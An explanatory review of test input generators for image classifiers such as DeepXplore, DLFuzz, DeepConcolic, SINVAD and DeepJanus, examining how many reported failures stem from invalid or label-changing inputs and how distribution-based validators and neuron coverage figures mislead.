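# How many failures found by neural network test generators come from invalid inputs

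## What makes a failing test input invalid

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples, and its developers then test it on other labelled examples held back from training. Labelling pictures is expensive, and the held-back set may contain few of the cases that will cause trouble in use. Since about 2017, software engineering researchers have therefore built test input generators, programs that produce new inputs meant to make a network err. They have usually measured a generator's success by the number of errors it provoked. From 2020 on, several groups re-examined those errors to find out how many were genuine, because a program that alters a picture until the classifier gets it wrong can also alter it so much that no label is correct.

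Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each centred on a black background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains about 600,000 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, some with a neighbouring digit in the frame. The version of ImageNet that most classifier studies use contains about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "pizza".

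### The inherited label

A generator starts from a seed, an existing input with a known label, normally one that the network classifies correctly. It changes the seed, runs the network on the result and compares the output with the seed's label, which the changed input inherits. If the output and the label differ, the generator records a failure, and the changed input is a failing input.

The rule is still in use. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) applied changes such as brightness, contrast, fog and blur to the 9,860 MNIST test images that their network labelled correctly. They called an altered image a "corner case" if the network then mislabelled it, and they report 163,327 of these for MNIST. One of their SVHN examples is the kind of failure a tester hopes for, a "6" that anyone can still read but that the network labels "5" after an automatic contrast adjustment.

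Generators give each new picture the label of its seed because nobody has labelled the new picture. Software testers call this lack of a known correct output the oracle problem. Designers get round it by making changes they hope are too small to alter the picture's meaning. Some limit the distance in pixel values between the new picture and its seed. Vekariya and colleagues set no such limit, because fog or a shift in lighting alters the whole picture but leaves the object as it was. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that the pixel-changing tools in their study either set no limit or limited only each single step, so many small steps could add up to a large change.

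Some newer generators do not use a seed image. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of generative model to generate the starting image from a class label or a written prompt, and took the requested class as the expected label. An image entered the search only if the classifier under test gave it that label, so the only check on the label before the search began was that classifier's own output.

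The same paper gives the quantity that steers its search. For an image $x$ it is

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the network's confidence score for class $i$. The search keeps the images with the lowest values and stops at the first negative one, where some other class has overtaken the expected one. Nothing in the formula depends on what a person would see. If the expected label is 5, smearing the digit may lower the value. Closing the lower loop of the 5 until it is a well-formed 6 will lower it too, and a good classifier should respond to that change more reliably than to smearing. So one would expect better classifiers to attract more false alarms, and Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of their own that points this way: failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the classifier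 under test was of high quality.

### Why a network accepts anything

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. A square root function, for example, should raise an error when it receives a negative number, and programmers call the condition it enforces a precondition. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a valid input in conventional testing as one that belongs to the program's input domain and that the program can execute.

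Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, compare conventional programs with neural networks. The specification of a conventional program maps each input in a valid set $V$ to a proper output and every other input to an error value $e$. Testing such a program on an invalid input therefore still shows whether the program rejects it.

A classifier usually has no counterpart of $e$. Any array of numbers of the right shape goes in, and a score for each class comes out. FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, happens to share MNIST's format of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a digit classifier will take a picture of a shirt and output a digit without complaint. Riccio and Tonella's example is an animal classifier that receives a photograph of a car and returns the name of an animal. What developers want from the network is high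 accuracy on valid inputs, which Dola and colleagues write as

$$\Pr(\mathcal{N}(i) = \mathcal{S}(i) \mid i \in V) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

with $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{S}$ for the specification and $\epsilon$ for the tolerated error rate. The condition covers $V$ only. For a shirt there is no right digit, and so no wrong one.

With 256 grey levels per pixel, the MNIST format allows about $10^{1888}$ different pictures, and almost all of them lie outside $V$ because they don't look like a digit. A generator that changes individual pixels can therefore easily leave $V$.

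### Two meanings of "valid"

Everything now depends on how one draws the border of $V$, and researchers have drawn it in two ways.

Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a person who knows the field can "confidently assign a label" from the task's list. They separate validity from realism. For example, a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. Requiring confidence excludes a scrawl halfway between a 5 and a 6, even if it looks like ordinary handwriting.

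Dola and colleagues count an input as valid if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. They train a generative model on the same data as the classifier and reject pictures that score below a threshold. In the main experiments this model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. They reason that a classifier's accuracy carries over only to inputs like those it was trained on, so we have no grounds to expect a correct output for a picture when the training set held few similar ones.

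A valid input is one that a person can confidently give a label from the task's set, while an in-distribution input is one that a model of the training data scores as similar to that data. Inputs often have both properties, but a valid input can be out of distribution. For example, a clear MNIST digit with slight noise added to its background is valid because anyone can read it. However, every background in the MNIST training set is completely black, and Riccio and Tonella found that automated validators (programs that class inputs as valid or invalid without a person looking at them) tended to reject images with added noise like this.

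The reverse happens with ImageNet. SINVAD, a generator that searches the internal space of a generative model, produced pictures that both validators in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted as in-distribution. Human raters found no real-world object in some of them. The textures and shapes resembled those in ImageNet photographs, but together they formed "an incoherent patch of disparate elements".

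Human recognition is the more natural standard for judging whether a reported failure is real. Generators exist largely to find out whether a network copes with inputs beyond its original dataset, and testing against the training distribution rejects some of the inputs that would show this. A user who writes a digit on grimy paper, for example, will still expect the machine to read it. The distribution test takes little effort, needs no raters, and does not count failures against a network under conditions its developers never meant it to handle. But it serves better as a stand-in for human recognition, and researchers can measure its accuracy in that role.

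### When the label no longer holds

Neither standard depends on the label of the seed. A clear 6 is valid, and very probably in-distribution, whichever digit it was generated from. Researchers therefore also need to know whether an input is label-preserving, meaning that it is valid and people still give it the label of its seed. Failing inputs that are label-preserving are true failures, which Riccio and Tonella call "true misclassifications".

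Test generators do change labels in practice. All the digit seeds in Riccio and Tonella's experiment were 5s, but human raters read one of the SVHN images that SINVAD made from them as a 1.

A reported failure is false if the picture shows nothing recognisable, something outside the task, or a good example of another class. The table illustrates these cases and a few related ones, using an imaginary seed that shows a 5 and is labelled 5.

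| The altered picture shows | Network outputs | Generator records | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| a clear 5 | 3 | failure | true failure |
| an almost white square | 3 | failure | false: there is nothing to recognise |
| a neat letter S | 8 | failure | false: recognisable, but outside the task |
| a clear 6 | 6 | failure | false: the network is right |
| a clear 6 | 3 | failure | the network is wrong, but 5 is no longer the right label |
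| a clear 6 | 5 | no failure | a mistake that the count misses |

DeepXplore, one of the first generators, has produced images close to the white square. Riccio and Tonella found that its setting for imitating changes in light turned some digits almost completely white or black. No output would be correct for such a picture, yet the generator's rule treats 5 as correct and the other nine digits as errors. A network that picked digits at random would therefore fail the test nine times in ten. For the clear 6 that the network labels 6, the rule counts the correct answer as an error, so a better classifier is more likely to fail the test.

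The last two rows are awkward for any recount. If a 5 has become a 6 and the network outputs 3, the network has made a mistake, but a count of true failures leaves it out because the picture no longer carries the seed's label. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, write the condition for a failure as

$$\text{oracle}(X') \neq \phi_P(X')$$

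where $X'$ is the generated picture, $\phi_P$ the classifier and the oracle gives the correct label of the picture as it now stands. Taken alone, this inequality would admit the 6 that the network labels 3, and also the 6 that it labels 5. Weissl and colleagues add the requirement that the original label survive, which removes both. So the number of true failures is a slightly strict measure of what a generator has found. It has one practical advantage: the tester can say in advance what the right answer was supposed to be.

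### What false failures cost

Somebody has to look at each failure to decide whether it needs fixing. Dola and colleagues warn that developers who must go through large numbers of meaningless pictures may stop using the tools. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), human assessors confirmed only 11 of 25 fault-revealing MNIST images when the generative model ran without the restraint the paper studies, and each confirmed case took 42 seeds. With the best setting, the confirmed share rose to 80%. These percentages are rough because they come from two assessors and 25 images, but at a rate anywhere near 11 in 25, a tester with 163,327 corner cases to review would have to look through many images that would not be confirmed.

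Invalid inputs can also inflate the scores testers use to judge a test set. The most common score is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a threshold. In conventional software, an invalid input exercises only the code that checks and rejects it, but in a network, valid and invalid inputs activate largely the same neurons. Dola and colleagues measured coverage on a small MNIST classifier with 52 neurons, using the first 100 in-distribution and out-of-distribution images from the test generator DeepXplore. The in-distribution images alone reached a coverage of 0.692. Adding the out-of-distribution images, which they class as invalid, raised coverage to 0.808, or six more neurons. In the same comparison for DLFuzz, another generator, the out-of-distribution images did not increase coverage.

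Third, invalid inputs can lead people to wrong conclusions. Maryam and colleagues describe counting the failures triggered within a fixed budget as a standard way to compare generators. By that measure, a generator that quickly corrupts images can outscore one that alters them carefully, and a sound classifier can look fragile. Invalid inputs may also distort retraining results. Vekariya and colleagues retrained their networks on corner cases and saw average accuracy on held-out corner cases rise from 2.82% to 80.36%. If the alterations had changed the class of some images, a network trained on the original labels would learn to classify a 6 as a 5, for example, and accuracy would rise on a held-out set with the same kind of wrong labels. Vekariya and colleagues include a validity assessment report with their published data, which other researchers could use to start checking for this problem.

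## What the generators' authors claimed

Much of the material that later researchers re-examined came from six generators published between 2017 and 2021, usually with a failure count or a coverage figure among the main results. Dola and colleagues write that none of the generators they review checks whether its inputs follow the training distribution. Riccio and Tonella (2022) go further and write that existing generators ignore validity and assume that a generated input keeps its seed's label. The original papers only partly support this. One team looked through every image its tool had produced, another relied on an experiment with human participants, and a third recruited crowd workers.

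Only some of the generators take the expected answer from a label that a person assigned to the seed.

| Generator | What it changes | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels, in a preset pattern | other networks built for the same task |
| DLFuzz | pixels, in small steps | the network's own output for the seed |
| DeepConcolic | pixels, as a constraint solver dictates | the network's own output for the nearest labelled image |
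| SINVAD | the compressed code from which a model rebuilds an image | the network's own output for the seed |
| Feature Perturbations | the early layers of an image-generating network | the class requested from that network |
| DeepJanus | the curves that make up a digit or a road | the seed's label, or the lane the car should keep |

### Changing pixels: DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced both the tool and neuron coverage. Programmers measure how much of a program a test set has exercised by the share of code lines that it runs. This tells them little about a neural network, because ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for each network that Pei and colleagues tested. The same ten inputs activated at most 34% of any network's neurons. They therefore counted neurons instead. In symbols, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ on a network with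 neurons $N$ is

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$ and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The value depends heavily on $t$, since a higher threshold leaves fewer neurons activated.

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that perform the same task, and a seed that all of them label alike. It picks one network $j$ at random and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. It then changes the seed to increase

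$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in the shared label $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the aims. The search works by gradient ascent: it calculates how each pixel affects the total, moves the pixels a step in the direction that increases it, and repeats until the networks disagree.

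Without constraints, this procedure would scatter changes over the whole picture, so Pei and colleagues allow only certain patterns. The "light" setting brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, "occlusion" changes one small rectangle, and "blackout" adds many tiny dark squares that imitate dirt on a lens. Pei and colleagues rely only on these rules to keep images "valid and realistic", and report no check by human raters. The rules limit the pattern of a change but not its total size.

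Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks and five datasets, with 2,000 seed inputs for each network. It found 1,073, 1,968 and 827 inputs on which the networks disagreed for the three MNIST networks, and at least 1,969 for each of the three ImageNet networks. Finding each input took less than a second on average on a laptop. They described the results as thousands of incorrect behaviours.

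This count does not, strictly, assume that the seed's label survives. If a picture has exactly one correct label, two networks that disagree about it cannot both be right. A 5 that has turned into a 6 still exposes a mistake, although the mistaken network may be the one that still outputs 5. The argument fails for a picture that shows nothing, which has no correct label. The seed's label matters more when Pei and colleagues retrain networks on the generated images, because they label each image by majority vote, which can put the new 6 into the training set as a 5. They nevertheless report that retraining on 100 generated images improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining on random or adversarial images did. (Adversarial images carry changes, normally tiny ones, that somebody designed to mislead a network.)

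Pei and colleagues warned against judging a generator by the number of failures it finds. They noted that for image tasks, anyone can produce more failures with the same cause by making tiny changes to an existing one. They preferred diversity, which they measured as the average pixel distance between the generated images and their seeds. In one of three MNIST runs, adding neuron coverage to the search raised this distance from 237.9 to 283.3 and lowered the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. But an image further from its seed is less certain to keep the seed's label, so changes that increase measured diversity can also produce false failures.

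### Small steps: DLFuzz

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, wanted to do without the extra networks. They borrowed from fuzzing, a method of testing programs with large numbers of altered inputs, which also underlies the later tool DeepHunter. DLFuzz changes an image to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

where $c$ is the network's confidence in its original label, the $c_i$ are its confidence in the $k$ next most likely labels, and the $n_i$ are the outputs of $m$ neurons chosen to raise coverage. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10. Altered images that raise coverage and stay close to the seed join a queue for further changes, so one seed can give rise to several failing inputs. A failure occurs when the network's label changes.

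Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three MNIST and three ImageNet networks. They claimed that DLFuzz found 338.59% more failing inputs on average, with 89.82% smaller changes, 2.86% higher neuron coverage and 20.11% less time per input. The first percentage comes from small counts, because each network received only 20 seeds. On MNIST, DeepXplore returned 20 failing inputs, while DLFuzz returned 47 and 54 for two of the networks. The largest gain, 584.62%, came from an ImageNet comparison in which DLFuzz found 89 and DeepXplore found 13. DeepXplore moves on from a seed once the networks disagree, so its 20 MNIST failures probably came one from each seed. If so, the MNIST gain came from reporting several altered versions of the same seeds, the kind of multiplication Pei and colleagues had warned about.

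DLFuzz's claim to make smaller changes matters more for validity. On the smallest MNIST network, the average distance from the seed was 0.28 for DLFuzz and 8.26 for DeepXplore, and in the published examples only DeepXplore's changes are visible. Guo and colleagues also checked all 366 failing inputs by eye and found none that had changed its identity. This is direct evidence for their failure count, because DLFuzz treats every change of output as a mistake, which assumes that the input's identity stays the same.

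But Guo and colleagues were checking their own tool, and they do not describe how they judged doubtful cases. Their check also covers only the settings they used. They limited the distance from the seed to less than 0.02, but in their pseudocode this limit decides only which images stay in the queue for further changes. An image that changes the network's label counts as a failure whatever its distance, and the reported average distance of 0.28 is well above 0.02, if both figures use the same scale. They add that a user can raise the limit to keep more images. Anyone who did so, or who ran the tool for longer, could not rely on their inspection.

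### Constraint solving: DeepConcolic

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method that alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving equations for the next input. ("Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic".) Their tool, DeepConcolic, relies on the neurons in many networks acting as switches, which pass on a positive value and output zero otherwise. Once every switch's position is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard solvers can handle.

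To activate a neuron that no test has yet activated, DeepConcolic runs the existing tests and picks the one that comes closest to activating it. It then sets up linear equations for a new image that would activate the neuron without switching any neuron in the earlier layers on or off. A solver looks for the image nearest to the existing test that satisfies these equations. For some distance measures, DeepConcolic uses a different optimisation method instead of the linear equations.

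DeepConcolic's main result was coverage. From a single MNIST image, it reached a neuron coverage of 97.60% or 95.91%, depending on the distance measure, while DeepXplore reached between 80.77% and 82.68% under its three settings. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for a run. Failures were a secondary result. The highest share of adversarial tests for any combination of dataset, distance measure and coverage criterion was 13.93%, and the other combinations produced between 0.02% and 7.71%.

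DeepConcolic does contain a step named "validity check". A new image $t'$ passes if

$$\exists\, t \in O : \|t - t'\| \leq b$$

where $O$ is a set of images whose classification the tester trusts and $b$ is a fixed distance. So "valid" here means close to a labelled image, and neither a person nor a model of the training data has to recognise anything. The expected output is whatever the network gives for the nearest image in $O$. In effect, Sun and colleagues assume that the label holds everywhere within the distance $b$.

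How safe this is depends on $b$. When collecting adversarial examples, they allowed changes to up to 100 pixels, or a change of up to 0.3 in every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing 100 of them would probably be enough to close the lower loop of a 5. Some of the failures differed from a labelled image by only one pixel or by the smallest possible change in brightness, so the label surely still applies to them. Other published examples gradually reverse black and white. Sun and colleagues describe the images as resembling "human perception" but report no test with people.

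### Searching inside a generative model: SINVAD and Feature Perturbations

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) objected to pixel changes. They argued that if a network fails on a strangely perturbed image that nobody is likely to meet, it is unclear how to fix the fault or whether it matters. To search only among plausible images, they approximated that set with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent vector (400 numbers in their MNIST model), and its decoder rebuilds an image from such a list.

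SINVAD takes the latent vector of a test image $i_0$, creates a population of slightly altered copies, decodes each into an image $i$ and runs the classifier on it. A genetic algorithm then recombines and alters the copies, and favours those with a low value of

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N_c(i) = N_c(i_0) \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N_c$ is the label from the classifier and $E$ is the encoder. The search therefore looks for the image most similar to the original that receives a different label.

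To support their claim that SINVAD generates plausible images, Kang and colleagues compared it with the same kind of search on raw pixels. The pixel search produced something like static, while SINVAD produced a digit-like shape that scored equally well on the search target. They considered human perception the "only true guide", so they compared the images by eye, but they recruited no raters. They also acknowledged that an autoencoder trained on a limited sample may represent the set of plausible images poorly.

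Kang and colleagues often wanted ambiguous images. The formula above pushes the search towards the boundary between two classes, and they give a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 as an example of a success. To confirm that such images lie near a boundary, they switched off random neurons in the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied over 10,000 images. The variation was 0.7456 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 0.1365 for ordinary test images. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 helps locate a boundary, but it is not a valid input, and the network makes no mistake by choosing either one.

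Kang and colleagues came closest to a failure count with the "class escape rate", the share of attempts in which SINVAD turns an image of one class into one that the network assigns to another. When they deliberately mixed up the labels of a growing share of the 0s and 1s in the training data, the escape rate rose well before the test error did. Comparing networks this way can still work if the true class of some images has changed, provided such images are about equally common for each network. But counting each escape as a fault in the network is correct only if the image still belongs to its original class every time.

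In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) produced ImageNet pictures with a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes a class name and a list of random numbers, so the requested class serves as the expected label. Their method, Feature Perturbations, adds small amounts to the activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers instead of changing the finished picture. These early layers control features such as the shape and position of objects, while later layers control texture and colour. The search follows the gradient until the classifier confidently gives a chosen wrong answer.

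"Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks" claimed to find faults that existing methods could not. Its method detected faults planted in classifiers, like a network telling "castle" from "palace" by whether the sky is cloudy. The paper also reported new faults in leading ImageNet classifiers.

In earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues, human participants judged that about 80% of the generated tests kept the label of the seed. Dunn and colleagues considered this "certainly high enough to reveal faults", and it probably is, since a tester needs only some genuine examples to show that a fault exists. A count of failures is less reliable, because if the rate carries over, about 20 of every 100 reported failures do not have the expected label. The rate may not carry over exactly, because it comes from an earlier paper and the 2021 experiments restricted the changes to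 six layers. Dunn and colleagues also did not penalize the size of the changes, and relied instead on the search starting from zero and growing slowly.

### Redrawing the digit: DeepJanus

Riccio and Tonella's *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that changes the shapes in an input instead of editing pixels directly or using a learned model to generate images. It traces an MNIST digit into smooth curves, moves the control points that shape them, and converts the drawing back into a 28 by 28 image. The strokes remain smooth, so a small change looks like different handwriting. For a lane-keeping car in a simulator, DeepJanus changes the curves of a road in the same way, with rules that keep the road inside a square and stop it from crossing itself.

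DeepJanus searches for pairs of very similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it does not. Its evolutionary algorithm rewards pairs whose inputs are close together and pairs that differ from those already found. Riccio and Tonella call the resulting set the frontier of behaviours, the edge of the region in which the network works.

In this design, a frontier made up of invalid inputs is evidence that the network works well. A good digit classifier should start to fail only when a 5 has become unrecognisable or looks like another digit, so only the part of the frontier that lies among valid inputs reveals a defect. The tool still treats a digit as misclassified when the output differs from the seed's label, and one of Riccio and Tonella's own examples is a 5 whose upper part has closed into a circle, so that it could be read as a 9. But they did not automatically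 count such cases as faults. They had 20 crowd workers assess the digits, and they compared the roads with American guidelines for highway design.

DeepJanus's developers reported that the well-trained driving system failed almost only on roads that break the guidelines, while the poorly trained one also failed on many acceptable roads. They also ran DLFuzz and found that its failing inputs were more alike and less realistic than those from DeepJanus. Guo and colleagues, who built DLFuzz, had found that the digit or object stayed the same in all 366 of their images. Both findings can be true, because an unrealistic 5 may still be recognizable as a 5.

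## A model of the training data as judge

DeepJanus's developers had crowd workers look at its digits, and repeating this check on another tool means recruiting people again. Dola and colleagues tried to avoid the need for people by using a model of the training data to check the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. Later studies call their validator DAIV. The images it rejects are out-of-distribution by its measure, but may still be readable.

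### From a picture to a verdict

The model is a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that SINVAD uses to produce images. Dola and colleagues use it to score them. Their decoder, which follows a design by An and Cho for detecting anomalies, does not output a finished picture. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation that together describe the pixel values to expect. For an image $x$ the validator computes

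$$(\mu_z, \sigma_z) = f(x), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_z, \sigma_z), \qquad (\mu_{\hat{x}}, \sigma_{\hat{x}}) = g(z), \qquad p = p(x \mid \mu_{\hat{x}}, \sigma_{\hat{x}})$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder. The encoder turns the picture into a small region of latent vectors. The validator draws one vector $z$ at random from that region, and the decoder turns it into expected pixel values with a margin around them. The result $p$ is the reconstruction probability, which tells how probable the original picture is given those expectations. If $p$ falls below a threshold $\alpha$, the validator rejects the picture.

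Training raises the probability that the autoencoder assigns to its training images. An autoencoder trained on digits should therefore assign a low probability to a picture of a shirt, since it has only learned to rebuild digits. Validators may also reject clear digits with faint noise behind them because the decoder can learn to predict a black background with almost no margin for variation, which makes even a slight deviation improbable.

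To set $\alpha$, Dola and colleagues needed images that certainly do not belong. They looked for a second dataset in the same format as the classifier's but with no categories in common. For MNIST they took the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, and for SVHN they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They scored both datasets, tried a range of thresholds taken from the scores, and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

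$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of rejected images that come from the foreign dataset, and recall $R$ is the share of foreign images that the validator rejects. A threshold that rejects everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that rejects only the strangest images has high precision but poor recall.

The validator wrongly rejected 2.4% of the 26,032 house numbers in the SVHN test set, or about 625, and wrongly accepted 6.19% of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 619. So 9,381 of its 10,006 rejections were CIFAR-10 images, which makes precision, recall and the F-measure all about 0.94. It did better on MNIST, where it wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing images, for an F-measure of 0.99.

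Dola and colleagues appear to have measured these error rates on the same images that they used to set the threshold. This makes the validator look slightly more accurate than it is, but the effect is small because a single number fitted to tens of thousands of images cannot adapt much to them. The low rates on ordinary images help in interpreting the later results, because the seeds came from the same test sets. At 0.3%, the validator would reject one or two of 500 unaltered MNIST seeds, and at 2.4% it would reject about 12 of 500 SVHN seeds. Any much higher rate on generated images comes from the changes that the generators made to the seeds.

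The procedure depends on the model giving low scores to images unlike its training data, but generative models sometimes score such images higher than familiar ones. A variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, for example, can assign higher densities to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Dola and colleagues knew this and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them do not have the problem. Anyone using the validator on another dataset would have to check for this problem first.

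### What the validator rejected

The experiment covered eight classifiers. Four were MNIST networks with 52 to 1,300 neurons and accuracies of at least 98.66%, and four were SVHN networks with 2,248 to 28,884 neurons and accuracies of about 95 or 96%. Dola and colleagues chose the three generators to represent three families of methods from an earlier survey. They ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz with the settings from the original papers, using 500 random test images per dataset as seeds. DeepConcolic again started from a single image and ran for up to 12 hours.

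On average, the validator rejected 42% of the generated images. That average combines results across tools, networks and DeepXplore's three settings, and the individual shares range from under 1% to 100%. A different choice of settings would have changed the average, so the separate results are more informative.

DeepConcolic did worst. The validator rejected every image it generated, for all eight networks. Judging by the low shares of failures in the original experiments, most of these images were probably not failures, but any failures among them were rejected too. This result is weak evidence of how the tool would treat other images, because it comes from 12 hours of work on a single seed image.

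The share of DeepXplore's images that the validator rejected depended on the setting. It was above 90% with occlusion on all four MNIST networks, but under 1% with blackout. Most of an MNIST picture is already black, so adding dark squares may hardly change it. On SVHN, which consists of colour photographs, the validator did reject many blackout images, and on average it rejected more images from occlusion and blackout than from the light setting.

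The oddest result came from DeepXplore's light setting on MNIST, where the validator rejected 94% of the images for the smallest network, 63% for the third, and under 1% for the other two. DeepXplore applied the same rule each time to seeds from the same test set, so the difference probably comes from the networks under test. DeepXplore keeps changing an image until the networks disagree, and it may have needed far larger changes in some cases than in others. DLFuzz's rejection rates also varied widely on MNIST, from 36% to 46% for three networks and under 1% for the fourth. On SVHN they ranged from 9% to 20%.

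A generator's rejection rate therefore depends on the network it is testing. A developer who expected DLFuzz to produce 40% out-of-distribution images on a network like the fourth one would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 40. Subtracting a rejection rate from 100% also doesn't give the rate of true failures, because the validator ignores labels and may reject legible digits.

### A second model

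To see whether the answer depended on the autoencoder, Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and so gives the whole image an explicit probability. They set its threshold in the same way, against the same foreign datasets. On those datasets it did about as well as the autoencoder, with an F-measure of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.92 for SVHN. For MNIST, it rejected 0.14% of real digits and accepted 0.56% of the clothes. For SVHN, it rejected 2% of real house numbers and accepted 10.66% of the CIFAR-10 images.

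On the generated images, the two models gave these results:

| Generator and setting | MNIST, autoencoder rejected | MNIST, PixelCNN++ rejected | SVHN, autoencoder rejected | SVHN, PixelCNN++ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% for two networks, under 1% for two | a high share | fewer than for the other settings | fewer than for the other settings |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% | a high share | more than for light | more than for light |
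| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% | none | more than for light | more than for light |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for one | all | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepConcolic | all | all | all | all |

Dola and colleagues say that the two models' results follow the same trend, but that the number of invalid inputs is sensitive to the model. The first claim fits DeepConcolic and roughly fits DeepXplore, for which PixelCNN++ rejected somewhat fewer images than the autoencoder did. It is hard to accept for DLFuzz. On the fourth MNIST network, the autoencoder accepted more than 99% of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. DLFuzz produced fewer out-of-distribution digits than DeepXplore with occlusion when the autoencoder was the judge, but did as badly as DeepConcolic when PixelCNN++ was.

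Guo and colleagues inspected DLFuzz's failing inputs and found no changed digit or object. Dola and colleagues generated new digits using the settings Guo and colleagues had reported. It is much more likely that PixelCNN++ reacted to faint noise in the black background than that all of those digits had become unreadable. If so, its 100% figure is correct about the training distribution but nearly useless for estimating how many failures are false.

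### Between digits and clothes

The way the threshold is chosen probably explains how two models can agree almost perfectly on digits and clothes and then disagree completely about altered digits. Suppose, on an invented scale, that every real digit scores above 80 and every piece of clothing scores below 20. Any threshold between 20 and 80 separates the two datasets without error, giving an F-measure of 1. If a clear 5 with slight noise scores 50, a threshold of 30 accepts it and a threshold of 70 rejects it, and nothing in the two datasets favors either threshold.

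In the actual experiment the scores overlapped a little, so the F-measure narrowed the choice of threshold more than in this example. But none of the images used to set the threshold were noisy, smeared or brightened, so the F-measure could not test whether the threshold was right for such digits, which are almost all that test generators produce. A better calibration would need altered digits that someone has sorted into those people can read and those they can't.

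The experiment includes no human judgement of the generated images, and the sample images in the paper are only illustrations. Dola and colleagues list their choice of datasets, networks and coverage measures as limits of the study, and say that further models for detecting out-of-distribution inputs should be tried. These are fair points, but more models of the same kind would produce more classifications without showing which are correct. Riccio and Tonella later compared this validator's classifications with those of human raters.

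The study shows that DeepConcolic's images, and DeepXplore's occlusion images on MNIST, are far from the training data as measured by both models. A classifier's test accuracy therefore gives little reason to expect a correct answer on them. The study does not establish the broader claim that 42% of generated tests are invalid, and it gives no usable figure for DLFuzz.

### Recounting coverage

All three generators search for inputs that activate new neurons, and their developers reported high coverage as a merit. Dola and colleagues measured coverage separately for the accepted images, the rejected images, and both together. For neuron coverage, they counted a neuron as activated above a threshold of 0.25. They also used three measures based on the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into equal sections, here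 100, and gives the share of sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage gives the share of regions above and below the ranges that the tests reach. Strong neuron activation coverage looks only at the regions above.

For the smallest MNIST network, a version of the LeNet design with 52 neurons, the first two measures came out as follows.

| Generator | Measure | Accepted images | Rejected images | Both together |
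|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | neuron coverage | 38.5% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepXplore | k-multisection | 11.3% | 58% | 58.8% |
| DLFuzz | neuron coverage | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DLFuzz | k-multisection | 49.2% | 45.3% | 56.4% |
| DeepConcolic | neuron coverage | no images | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepConcolic | k-multisection | no images | 8.2% | 8.2% |

In the first row, the accepted images activated 20 of the 52 neurons, the rejected images activated 29, and both together activated 29. So the rejected images activated every neuron that the accepted ones did, plus nine more. A tester who saw only the total would report 55.8% coverage, when images resembling the training data had reached 38.5%. The gap is much larger for k-multisection coverage. Of the network's 5,200 sections, the accepted images reached about 590 and the rejected images about 3,020. Adding the accepted images to the rejected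 ones gained only about 40 sections. In DLFuzz's first row, by contrast, the accepted and rejected images activated exactly the same 26 neurons.

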